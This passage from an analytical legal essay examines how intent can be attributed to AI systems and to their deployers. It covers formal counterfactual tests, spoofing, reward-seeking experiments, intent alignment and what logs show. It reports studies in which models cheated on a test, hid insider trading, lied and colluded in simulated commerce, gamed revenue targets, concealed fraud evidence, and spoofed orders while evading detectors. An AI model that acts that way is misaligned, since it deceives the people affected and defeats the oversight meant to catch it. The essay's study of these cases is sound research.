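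Such a ban might not prevent companies without human managers. According to Gervais and Nay, AI systems can already lawfully run limited liability companies in several American states without continuous human oversight. A court could fine such a company, but if the offence required knowledge, it might find no human whose knowledge it could impute to the company. Making the program a legal person would not solve this problem unless the law also had a way to decide what a program knows or intends.

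## Formal definitions of intent and the meaning of intent in alignment research

Computer scientists have tried to define when a program intends an outcome and when it merely causes one. Their main idea is that a program intends an outcome if it acts in order to bring that outcome about. To test this, a researcher asks whether the program would still act if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

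In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

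A program is easier to test for intent than a person. Nobody can put a person back in the same situation to check what they intended, but an engineer can often do this with a program, change one fact and watch what it does.

### Causal models

A causal model is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use the philosophers' example of a runaway trolley. It will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man. The variable A is 1 if someone pulls the lever and 0 if not. The five die if O₁ = 1, and the man dies if O₂ = 1. The equations are O₁ = 1 − A and O₂ = A.

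A researcher can work out what would happen in a different world by replacing one equation with a fixed value and recalculating the rest. Fixing O₂ at 1 means that the man dies whether or not anyone pulls the lever. Someone who wants fewer deaths still has a reason to pull it, because doing so would save five people, and therefore does not intend to kill the man.

The definition also needs to describe the decision-maker. It uses the probabilities that the decision-maker gives to different states of the world, and a utility, which is a number for how good each result is from the decision-maker's point of view. Under the definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, someone who does act *a* intends to affect an outcome if it belongs to a set of outcomes that meets two conditions:

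1. If everything in the set were fixed as it would be under *a*, some alternative act would have at least as high an expected utility as *a*.
2. No smaller part of the set would have the same effect.

### The decoy order

Suppose a trading program is about to buy shares and can first post a large decoy sell order. The program gains $100 if the price falls far enough. The decoy raises the chance of this from 0.3 to 0.8 but has an expected cost of $10. The expected gain is 0.3 × $100 = $30 without the decoy and 0.8 × $100 − $10 = $70 with it, so the program places the decoy.

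| What would happen anyway | Value of placing the decoy | Value of not placing it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $70 | $30 |
| A 0.8 chance that the price falls | $70 | $80 |
| The other traders' losses | $70 | $30 |

If the program had the 0.8 chance whether or not it placed the decoy, it would do better to skip the decoy and save the $10. It therefore intends the price movement, as a means to its gain. If the other traders were going to lose money anyway, the program would still place the decoy, so their losses are at most a foreseen side effect.

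The second condition in the definition excludes the losses. A set containing both the price movement and the losses would also remove the reason to place the decoy, but the price movement alone is enough.

The definition refers to sets because people often act for several reasons. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man plants a bomb at a lunch table because he wants both guests dead, and either death would be reason enough. If one guest were going to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other. A test that fixed one outcome at a time would therefore imply that he intended neither death.

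### Choosing the variables and the alternatives

Whether an agent intended an outcome can depend on how someone models the situation. In a variant of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley stops only because it hits a man on the loop. If the model has separate variables for hitting him and his death, the person at the lever intends the first but not the second. If a single variable covers both, that person intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention is "very much model dependent".

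The choice of variables could decide a case about the decoy. The program gains because other traders sell to it too cheaply, so its gain is their loss. A defence expert could use separate variables for the gain and the losses, as the table does, and report that the losses were a side effect. A prosecution expert could reasonably use one variable for both and report that the losses were intended.

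Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, what an agent intends also depends on which alternative acts are considered. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when he could have taken another that pays the same and pleases his parents. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is the other job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose the alternatives, and suggest that they may include what society regards as the right thing to do.

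They also define what it means to intend a particular result. The result must be possible, and no other possible result may have a higher expected utility. A surgeon who operates on a dangerous cancer thus intends a cure, even if the patient dies.

Ward and colleagues object that the earlier definition can count results as intended even when the system has no influence over them. In their example, an algorithm recommends videos to maximise watching time, and sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running. The earlier definition counts this as intended because it is the best possible result for the algorithm. They instead require the system's choice to be an actual cause of the result, according to the system's own model of the world.

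They apply the test to particular circumstances as well as outcomes. If the decoy only ever makes a price fall more likely, the price would have fallen anyway in 30% of cases, and in those cases the program does not intentionally cause the fall. This matters little for a charge of spoofing, which does not require the price to move.

No formal definition of intent is generally accepted. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which develops a numerical measure of intention, notes that the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown called the search for a formal definition "the road to hell".

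### Matching the definitions to legal categories

These definitions capture purpose, including the means to an end, but leave out oblique intent. A man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance would not intend the passengers' deaths under either of them. Hal Ashton, whose requirements for a legally useful definition Ward and colleagues list in their appendix, wanted definitions that follow criminal law more closely. He distinguishes four kinds of intent:

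- *Direct intent*: the system had alternatives, could foresee that its act might cause the result, could tell whether the result had happened, and aimed at it.
- *Means-end intent*: the result was a necessary step towards something the system directly intended.
- *Oblique intent*: the result was an almost certain side effect of the act or of its success.
- *Ulterior intent*: the system is committed to a later act if certain conditions arise, and would then intend that act's result.

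An agent can directly intend an unlikely result. Otherwise an assassin who fired from a great distance could escape a finding of intent because the shot would probably miss.

The decoy shows how much the wording of oblique intent matters. The other traders lose money only if the price falls, which has a probability of 0.8. This is well short of the virtual certainty that *Woollin* requires, or the practical certainty that the *Model Penal Code* requires for knowledge. Under Ashton's definition, however, the program obliquely intends the losses, because it is enough that they are almost certain *if the plan works*.

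### The plan to cancel

The calculation above concerns an intent to move the price, whereas the American spoofing statute requires an intent to cancel the order.

One way to apply the counterfactual idea is to ask whether the program would still place the decoy order if it could not cancel. Suppose one decoy in ten is accepted and each acceptance costs $100, so a decoy costs $10 on average. If cancellation were impossible and someone accepted every decoy, placing one would gain $80 and cost $100, for a net loss of $20. The program would not place it, so its plan depends on cancelling.

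But an honest market maker might fail this test too, since it would post far fewer prices if it could not withdraw them. A better test is whether the program is better off when someone accepts the order or when nobody does. The market maker usually gains from a trade at its posted price, while the decoy program loses $100. Coscia's program was set to cancel orders after a partial fill, which suggests that it too was better off when nobody accepted them.

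Spoofing also involves a plan for a later act, which is closest to Ashton's ulterior intent. If engineers have frozen the program, they can examine what it will do in each situation and treat that as its commitment. This is harder if the program is still learning, because its response may change before the situation arises.

Tests of this kind could help where pattern detectors fail. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulated trading model that learned both to spoof and to make its spoofing look like legitimate market making. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) recounts another simulation, in which spoofing strategies adapted to evade successive detectors but became less effective as they did so. A program can disguise the pattern of its orders, but if it stops placing the large orders when an engineer guarantees the price movement, it is fairly clear that their purpose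 was to move the price.

### Testing systems that learn by trial and error

To use the basic definition, a researcher has to know the system's utilities and beliefs, which are rarely written down. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version. If the system changes its behaviour when the researcher guarantees an outcome in its actual environment, it intended that outcome. They prove that the two definitions give the same answer if the system always finds the best strategy after any change and switches only when it gains by switching. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately.

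They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. Researchers had trained a system by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later put the coin directly in front of the system, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end, so getting the coin was not its reason for running right. A second system, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had the coin, so in its case getting the coin was intended.

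Ward and colleagues concede that a complete test is infeasible because it would have to check every minimal set of outcomes that includes getting the coin. The experiment shows only that the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for the first system's behaviour.

Whether some of these systems have beliefs is also debatable. The Q-learning programs in the pricing experiments, for example, had no model to predict what would happen next. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies the legal philosopher Antony Duff's account, under which someone intends a result if they want it, believe that an act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A reward could stand in for the want, and training experience could stand in for the belief, though the paper concedes that this may be "stretching belief too far".

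The difficulty is greater for offences that involve deception. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning systems maximise reward without explicit understanding of economics or awareness of regulation. A simple program with no representation of other traders or their beliefs might learn that posting and cancelling large orders is profitable. The counterfactual test could still show that the program acts to move the price, but not that it acts to mislead anyone.

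### Language models

Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4. In one test, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told them to call an ambulance and not to treat themselves. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, it had intended to get the user to seek medical help. In another test, the researchers told the model to make a user say "banana". It kept hinting when the user said "apple" and stopped when the user said "banana".

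A third test gave an ambiguous result. The model translated instructions for making an explosive from French into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, and named it. On a naive reading, the refusal means that the model had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it had not intended to teach anyone to make it. Alternatively, it may have known all along, and the new wording made harmlessness count for more than helpfulness. Changing a sentence in a prompt can alter several things at once, so it is a much less precise intervention than moving a coin.

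In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) warns against inferring intent from a single deceptive answer. He imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the system will trade and then deny it, although nothing in the system selects the lie for its usefulness.

Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a model that gives the truthful answer a high score may still occasionally produce the false one. Shkolnikov would therefore look at the scores before the random choice. He would compare a false denial by a model that traded, which can protect its gains, with a false confession by a model that did not trade, which gains it nothing. If the model favours only the false denial, that is evidence that the benefit of misleading someone affects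 its answer. In his experiments on two families of models, some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without any such mechanism, but in other tests what the recipient knew did affect the model's preference for a deceptive answer.

He is also sceptical of an experiment in which GPT-4, playing an investment manager, traded on an inside tip and hid this from its fictional boss. He argues that the experiment does not show that the model came up with the aim to deceive on its own, because the researchers supplied the role and the pressure to perform. This is a good objection to claims about a model's independent motives, but it is weaker in law, because a person who lies to meet an employer's sales target still intends to lie.

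### Goals that do not stay fixed

Counterfactual tests work best when a system pursues the same goal from one trial to the next, and language models sometimes do not. In a goal-drift experiment reported in *Technical Report* (2025), models managed simulated stock portfolios with goals such as raising profits or lowering emissions, and spent part of the time pursuing a goal other than the one they had been assigned. The longer they did so, the further the goals they stated at the end departed from the original assignment.

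*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that a model's behaviour was robust to changes that left a task equally difficult, but could be influenced by objects that resembled goals and were irrelevant to the task. So if a trading program changes its behaviour after an engineer guarantees the price movement, the engineer should check that an unrelated change would not have had the same effect.

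Failure is also ambiguous, because a system may have a goal but lack the ability to achieve it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by measuring what a model can do on smaller subtasks, then testing how fully it uses those abilities on a larger task. This separates effort from ability, but only for goals the model was assigned, and a court would usually want to know whether a system intended an outcome that nobody assigned.

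### Changing what a model believes

The most informative recent experiment changes a model's beliefs instead of its surroundings. During training, an automated grader scores a model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what they want will behave the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by further training two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that neither could finish without breaking an explicit promise to be honest. They put the claims in training documents rather than in a prompt because a model might disbelieve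 claims in a prompt or recognise them as a test.

The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. What the model had learned about the grader therefore made a much larger difference late in training.

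This is strong evidence of why the late version acted as it did, because the two copies differed only in the documents they had learned from. It does not show that the model would break its promises for the same reason in every situation. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as specific to a kind of situation, since a model might think about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. They also found models that recognised the comparison as a test and sided with users because they expected graders to reward that.

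The method requires access to the model itself and the ability to train it further. A developer could use it, but a firm that rents a trading program usually could not.

### Scores and objective functions

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a simpler measure for regulators. An evaluator would score a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time, and coherence. The average would place the system at one of five levels, and systems at higher levels would get more human supervision. For example, an assistant that drafts and revises contracts might score about 3.0, so its developer might require a lawyer to approve important clauses. Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the test.

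The score may help people decide how closely to supervise a system, but it is weak evidence of intent in a particular case. A trading program could score highly on all five dimensions whether or not it meant to cancel a given order.

*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes that courts treat a system's objective function, the mathematical quantity that training maximises, as direct evidence of the system's purpose, and use this evidence to trace the culpability of the developer and deployer. But in CoinRun, a system rewarded for getting the coin learned to run to the end of the level instead. The objective function is therefore better evidence of what the developer chose to reward than of what the system learned to pursue.

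*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) avoids this problem by applying the definition from Ward and colleagues to the system's design. An outcome is intended if causing it is the reason for the system's architecture. Under this test, there is intent to spoof in a program built to place decoys, but not in the futures firm's program, whose developer built it to make a profit and had no decoys in mind.

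### Intent alignment

In AI safety research, "intent" often appears in the phrase "intent alignment". AI researcher Paul Christiano introduced this narrow definition of alignment, now usually called intent alignment, in 2018. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described it as the property that an AI system is "trying to do what you want it to do".

The definition concerns what the system is trying to do, so an aligned system can still make mistakes. In Christiano's example, an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it bought them because it believed the person wanted apples. Better information would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned.

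Christiano acknowledged that the definition was imprecise, partly because it is unclear what it means for an AI system to try to do something. He warned against assuming that a system aims at whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but most people are not trying to do that from day to day.

Three things can therefore come apart:

- the *wish*, which is what the user wants
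- the *goal specification*, which is the objective, instructions and prohibitions that people give the system
- the *learned goal*, which is what the trained system actually pursues

In the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI's models went looking for the answers to a hacking test. It is difficult to tell whether the fault lay in the specification or in what the models had learned to pursue. One comment in Scientific American describes the intrusion as cheating and denies that the system had "gone rogue": "It was asked to do something, and it did it." On that reading, the specification failed to rule out cheating. The model may instead have learned to pursue high scores even when it knew its developers would object.

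*Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes experiments to test whether the model hacked because of an innocent misunderstanding. One would tell the model that OpenAI's researchers will be watching the test closely, and see whether it then hacks less. If it did, that would suggest the model knew the researchers disapproved, which would make a misunderstanding less likely.

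### Aligned programs and unlawful users

An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its user wants, whether or not the user is acting lawfully. Suppose a trader asks an AI model to place decoy orders and cancel them before anyone accepts them, an illegal practice called spoofing. If the model understands the request and tries to do exactly what she wants, it is intent-aligned.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose the owner of a furniture shop tells a sales program to offer only the standard one-year guarantee. The developer trained the program on customers' ratings, and it learned to pursue high ratings even against instructions. It promises a buyer a ten-year guarantee. The program is misaligned, but the owner has not committed fraud, because she did not want the promise, know about it or have any reason to expect it. Under a statute such as UETA, however, the promise is attributable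 to the shop, and a buyer who reasonably relied on it could probably enforce the guarantee.

Some researchers therefore treat obedience to the law as a separate aim. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that much existing law uses concepts such as intent that "cannot be straightforwardly applied" to AI systems, and that solving this will require technical work and possibly changes to the law.

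## What a goal or instruction proves about the person who gave it

Computer scientists can test what goal a program was pursuing, but a court usually has to decide what a person wanted or knew. The goal specification is often the best evidence of that, because somebody wrote it before anything went wrong. But it may leave out part of what the user wanted, and the program may have learned a different goal.

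Suppose a dealer in used forklifts has a software agent answer buyers' emails. It tells a warehouse owner that a forklift has new brakes. The brakes are 12 years old, and the owner pays $3,000 more than the machine is worth. To win a claim for deceit, the owner must prove that someone at the dealer knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. The sales director wrote the software agent's instructions, which might have been any of these:

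1. "Tell buyers the brakes are new, even when they aren't."
2. "Maximise profit."
3. "Maximise profit and obey the law."
4. "Maximise profit. Never describe a part as new unless its service record confirms it." An employee also compares a sample of emails with the service records every week.

A court would attribute the email to the dealer in all four cases. The instruction matters because it is evidence of what the director had in mind.

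### An explicit order

The order to call old brakes new is strong evidence of purpose, because the director wanted buyers to believe something he knew would sometimes be false. He does not need to have seen this email or heard of this buyer, just as Michael Coscia did not need to know about each decoy order his software placed.

Other facts could still help the director. He might have written the order for a trial with invented buyers, and a colleague might then have connected the software to the real inbox without telling him. In that case, he would not have intended to deceive a real person. Or the software agent might have refused the order and described the brakes as new only because the workshop had mixed up two service records. His purpose would be just as bad, but his order would not have caused the false statement.

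Someone who hopes to profit from a lie has an obvious reason not to write such an order.

### Cheating without asking for it

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can leave the method to a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, they showed participants ten rolls of a die and paid them one US cent for each point reported, so that overstating a roll earned more. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine in one of three ways:

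- *Explicit rules*: for each of the six possible rolls, the participant entered the number the machine should report.
- *Examples*: the participant chose one of three sets of sample reports to train the machine. One set was honest, one sometimes overstated the roll, and one always reported a six.
- *A goal*: the participant set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

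About 95% of people were honest when they reported for themselves. When they delegated the reporting, the figure fell to about 75% for those who gave explicit rules, 50% for those who gave examples and 15% for those who set a goal. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were almost the same.

The 15% figure is low partly because only the most accurate setting was scored as honest. Anyone who left the dial in the middle counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead.

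Köbis and colleagues think people cheat less when they would have to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes a rule to report a six whenever the die shows a two cannot avoid knowing that they asked for a false report, but someone who turns a dial towards profit may earn the same extra money and can tell themselves that the machine chose the method. The vague instruction may also protect them in court, because the dial setting shows only that they wanted money, not that they wanted false reports.

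In this game, however, a jury could easily infer a wish for false reports, because nothing else increases the payment. A forklift dealer, by contrast, can increase profit honestly by buying more cheaply or answering emails faster. It therefore helps to ask whether the software agent could have met its goal lawfully. If the director had demanded that every old forklift sell within a week at the price of a new one, the agent would have had hardly any honest way to comply, and the target would have been much closer to an order to deceive.

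A hint also reveals more about the person who gave it than a bare target does. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". The contrast between doing right and earning more suggests that the participant knew the extra money would require cheating.

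### Fewer refusals

An employee may refuse a manager's request to lie. To compare how people and software respond to such requests, Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and they were not clearly more likely to ask a machine to cheat than a person. The researchers then gave the instructions to language models and to 975 people paid to comply.

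When told to cheat as much as possible, about half the people refused and reported honestly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79%. In a second task, where participants could hide income from a tax that went to the Red Cross, machine compliance fell to about 60%. People complied with roughly 25% to 40% of such requests across the two tasks. All four models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

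Software may carry out an instruction that an employee would refuse, but other people may still judge the person who gave it. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026) showed 300 observers how strongly a participant in a die game had told a person or an AI system to put profit before accuracy. Observers could give up some of their own money to report the participant. They did so more often when the instruction was more unethical, and it made no difference whether a person or an AI system had received it. Jurors might similarly judge a manager by the instruction, regardless of who carried it out, although the observers knew exactly what the instruction meant and jurors may not.

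### A bare profit target

An instruction to "maximise profit" is, by itself, poor evidence that the director wanted or foresaw a false statement, because almost every business seeks profit and most do so lawfully. A claim of recklessness or negligence depends on what he knew, or should have known, about how software agents pursue such a goal.

The most relevant experiments put language models in charge of a vending machine business for a simulated year. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports on one that Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School ran with Andon Labs. They told 20 models to maximise profit, but did not tell them to cut legal or ethical corners or forbid them from doing so. Each model started with $500 and a few snacks and drinks, and had to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and handle complaints. Some ran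 the only business in the simulation, while others competed in groups of four and could email each other.

The models denied refunds by calling defects normal product variation, invented company policies to avoid processing returns, and fixed prices with competitors. Three of them formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one found another undercutting the agreed prices. The researchers also charged the models for computing, and some responded by dismissing most refund requests, often without reviewing them. A manager who imposed such a charge only to control computing costs might not have expected it to lead to denied refunds.

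In *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously?*, Nair (2026) attributes very similar findings to a May 2026 study from New York University's Program on Corporate Compliance and Enforcement. That study is probably the same research.

Soltes and Jung showed what such software can do, but not how often. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) measured the frequency in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*. They examined 2,583 emails that 13 models sent one another in 20 runs of the same competitive simulation. The models were told to run their businesses profitably, with no rule for or against honesty or collusion. About 12.6% of the emails contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to collude. Such emails appeared in every run, and false claims made up about 65% of them.

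A language model classified the emails, and the researchers checked factual claims against the simulator's records. Two other models gave overall rates of 11.5% and 10.4%. One researcher also labelled emails, but only 50 of them. Those labels suggested that the classifier made more errors by missing bad emails than by flagging acceptable ones.

Soltes describes the misconduct he observed as deliberate, but Li and colleagues are more cautious. They had summaries of the models' reasoning for 218 of the emails they flagged, and only 33 of these summaries explicitly confirmed a bad intention. None of the 131 false factual claims in that group had such confirmation, and many may have been mistakes. For example, the models could have checked all 137 of their false claims about payments in their bank records.

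If the sales director knows that the software agent often makes false statements to buyers, he is aware of the relevant risk whether those statements are lies or mistakes, so this disagreement matters less in his case.

The choice of model could matter a lot. The proportion of bad emails ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% between models, though some models sent too few emails for a reliable ranking. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau and Fung, 2026) tested 16 models in a scenario where concealing evidence of fraud and harm served a company's profit. Most concealed it, but some strongly resisted. A director who tested his chosen model and found almost no false statements has a good answer to an accusation of recklessness, unlike one who found a high rate and used the model anyway.

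The state of the business may also matter, though the evidence is mixed. Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) report in *Claude Coke* that pressure to recover losses can change which tools software agents choose, and that the choices are often harmful. Li and colleagues found no clear link between falling revenue and bad emails, but they had only 196 emails to test.

If the director had never thought about false statements, the target alone would support a finding of negligence at most. It would support a finding of recklessness if he knew that this kind of software often makes false statements and added no check. If he left the software agent running after learning from complaints that it called the brakes new in nearly every sale, he would know it was practically certain to deceive more buyers.

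### Satisfying the letter of a goal

Sometimes a system satisfies the wording of its goal in a way that the person who wrote it did not want. AI researchers call this specification gaming. It usually happens because the goal refers to something easy to measure, such as recorded revenue, instead of what the person cares about.

In *CoffeeBench* (2026), language models ran coffee companies in a simulated economy. GPT-6 Astra managed a roaster with a target of $20,000 in revenue. On the first day, it proposed that it and a competitor each sell the other its starting 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 per kilogram. Each would record $30,000 in revenue without selling anything to an outside customer. When GPT-6 Astra also managed the other roaster, the two made trades of this kind. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but always declined such trades, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash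 accepted them in most runs.

When the researchers changed the target from revenue to net income, two GPT-6 Astra roasters still made circular trades. The accounting rules did not revalue stock at the end of the period, so each roaster could book its own sale as profit and keep the overpriced coffee it had bought on its books at the price it had paid.

The owner of a coffee business who gives a software agent a revenue target presumably wants customers to buy coffee. If the agent records false sales to meet the target, and a bank lends money based on the inflated accounts, the target does not show that the owner meant to mislead the bank. But anyone familiar with specification gaming should see that a target based only on recorded revenue gives the agent an incentive to record false sales.

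Negligence law often depends on whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that AI developers should not escape liability for personal injury just because the particular chain of events was novel, complex or obscure. This argument is persuasive when the *kind* of harm is familiar. The forklift dealer should expect that a program with a sales goal may make false claims about forklifts, even if nobody could predict which claims. The argument is less persuasive if the program breaks into a competitor's website, unless similar software has done so before.

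A history of specification gaming is weaker evidence of recklessness, because the director may never have heard of it. In March 2026, the law firm Debevoise warned in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* that such tools may "generate strategies to meet goals that developers did not program". That publication helps show what a careful dealer would have known, but the buyer would need other evidence to show what this director knew, such as his reply to a colleague who had forwarded the warning.

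### A general instruction to obey the law

Adding "obey the law" to the prompt is some evidence that the director did not want buyers deceived. The evidence is weak because the words take no effort to add, and he may put them in every prompt. They might even suggest that he had thought about unlawful methods, though most people who add them probably just mean to be careful.

A general instruction to "obey the law" may also not work well. Köbis and colleagues tried three additions to requests for maximum cheating in the die game: a reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a roll is dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating with any of them. The other three models mostly continued unless the prohibition came at the end of the participant's own instruction. "Obey the law" is closest to the general reminder about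 fairness and integrity, which did little to stop those three models.

Telling a software agent the penalty for breaking a rule might make it more likely to break the rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested 12 models as purchasing chatbots that had to follow environmental rules. Stating the penalty could lead a model to treat the rule as a cost and conclude that breaking it was worthwhile.

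The director would be in a much better position if he had tested the software agent and found that the instruction nearly eliminated false statements. If he learned from complaints that the instruction made little difference and relied on it anyway, he would probably be reckless. If he wrote to a colleague that the instruction was only "for the lawyers" and that he expected the software to ignore it, that message could help prove that he wanted the sales the lies would bring.

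### Specific limits and monitoring

The rule about service records is better evidence of care because it prohibits the exact statement that harmed the buyer. Specific wording can also work better. In a pricing simulation in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), telling agents to avoid collusion as well as pursue profit removed the extra profit. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* recommends that companies treat a software agent's objective as a "control document" that explicitly bans price coordination with competitors and false claims to the other side.

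DLA Piper (2025) describes tests in which even the specific instruction "do not blackmail" reduced harmful behaviour without eliminating it. The weekly check is therefore important, and the dealer should find out whether the check works with the model it uses.

In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez compared three kinds of oversight for pricing software: recording its decisions, asking it to revise them once, and vetoing them. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, while requests for revision worked best for DeepSeek-Chat V3. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above the competitive level under all three.

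If the director tested the limit and the employee did the checks, a single false email would show little fault on the director's part. The buyer could at most argue that he was negligent because the sample was too small or the service records were too unreliable. But if the employee reported that one email in eight contained a false claim and the director did nothing, the director would know that false statements were continuing. If he cancelled the checks because they were reducing sales, a jury might infer that he wanted the false statements to continue.

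Soltes suggests that the simplest solution may be to hold managers responsible for the software they oversee, but he points out that automation loses much of its benefit if a person has to review every decision. The dealer could instead check the riskiest emails more often. In the study by Li and colleagues, the odds of a bad email were 1.65 times as high if the other side had recently sent one. They were 1.58 times as high when the sender was low on stock, though that link was weaker when other models classified the emails.

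Prosecutors may also consider these precautions when deciding whether to charge a company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) directs them to consider how adequate and effective the compliance programme was at the time of the offence and at the time of the charging decision. According to Law360's *DOJ Adds AI Risk To Corporate Compliance Program*, they now look at how companies manage the risks of AI as well. A good programme may therefore help the dealer avoid charges even if an employee had the necessary intent.

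Precautions matter less under rules that do not depend on intent. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that American consumer protection liability extends to what a company's software agents do.

### A developer's published rules

Developers also write general rules for their models before a deployer adds a goal. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its general-access Claude models. According to the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the document explains why Anthropic wants certain behaviour and sets firm rules for some high-stakes situations. If Claude's aims conflict, it should generally prioritise safety, meaning that it should not undermine appropriate human oversight. Anthropic chose this priority because its current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

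If a Claude model deceived a buyer or resisted correction, Anthropic could cite its constitution for Claude as evidence that it did not want such behaviour and had tried to prevent it. A claimant could cite the document's stated reason for putting safety first as evidence that Anthropic knew its training might fail.

The admission that models may have flawed values is too general to show that anyone at Anthropic knew this model would describe old brakes as new. More specific publications are stronger evidence. Anthropic has published case studies of models altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript, and a claimant whose records a model had altered could rely on these. But the same research was meant to help developers measure such failures and build safeguards, so it also supports Anthropic's claim to have taken care. The court would still need to know what safeguards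 followed.

If Anthropic's researchers had kept the failures they found private, the company would still have known about them, and a court might have learned this from internal documents. Treating every published warning as an admission of fault would mainly discourage developers from warning their customers.

The constitution is much weaker evidence about the forklift dealer. A director who chose a model with published rules against deception took a sensible precaution, but he did not write those rules and may never have read them. If he did read them, he learned that the developer does not fully trust its own training. He could not reasonably treat the constitution as a reason to skip his own checks.

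Written rules are also weaker evidence of what a developer wanted if the training rewarded something else. Suppose a developer publishes a rule against false statements but rewards its sales model only for completed sales, and its tests show that the model makes more false statements as training continues. The decision to keep rewarding sales would then be stronger evidence of what the developer wanted than the rule. Elise Bant's theory of systems intentionality would support the same conclusion.

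## What an agent's logs can prove

A goal or instruction is evidence of what someone wanted before a software agent started work, while the log records what the agent then did. The log may also show when people found out about a problem and how they responded. A person who asked for nothing unlawful can still learn what the agent is doing and let it continue.

### What a useful log contains

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log records both actions but leaves out an earlier version of the email, which an automatic check blocked, and the approval a person gave after the program rewrote it and tried again. An investigator who sees only the final email can't tell whether it was routine or a successful attempt to get around the check.

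For a dispute about intent, a useful log would record:

- who gave the program its task, on whose behalf, and within what limits
- the exact instructions, and who wrote or changed each version
- the versions of the model and the surrounding software
- the information the program received
- each action in full, including details such as price, quantity and recipient
- each approval, and what the approver could see at the time
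- each alert, who opened it, and what they did next

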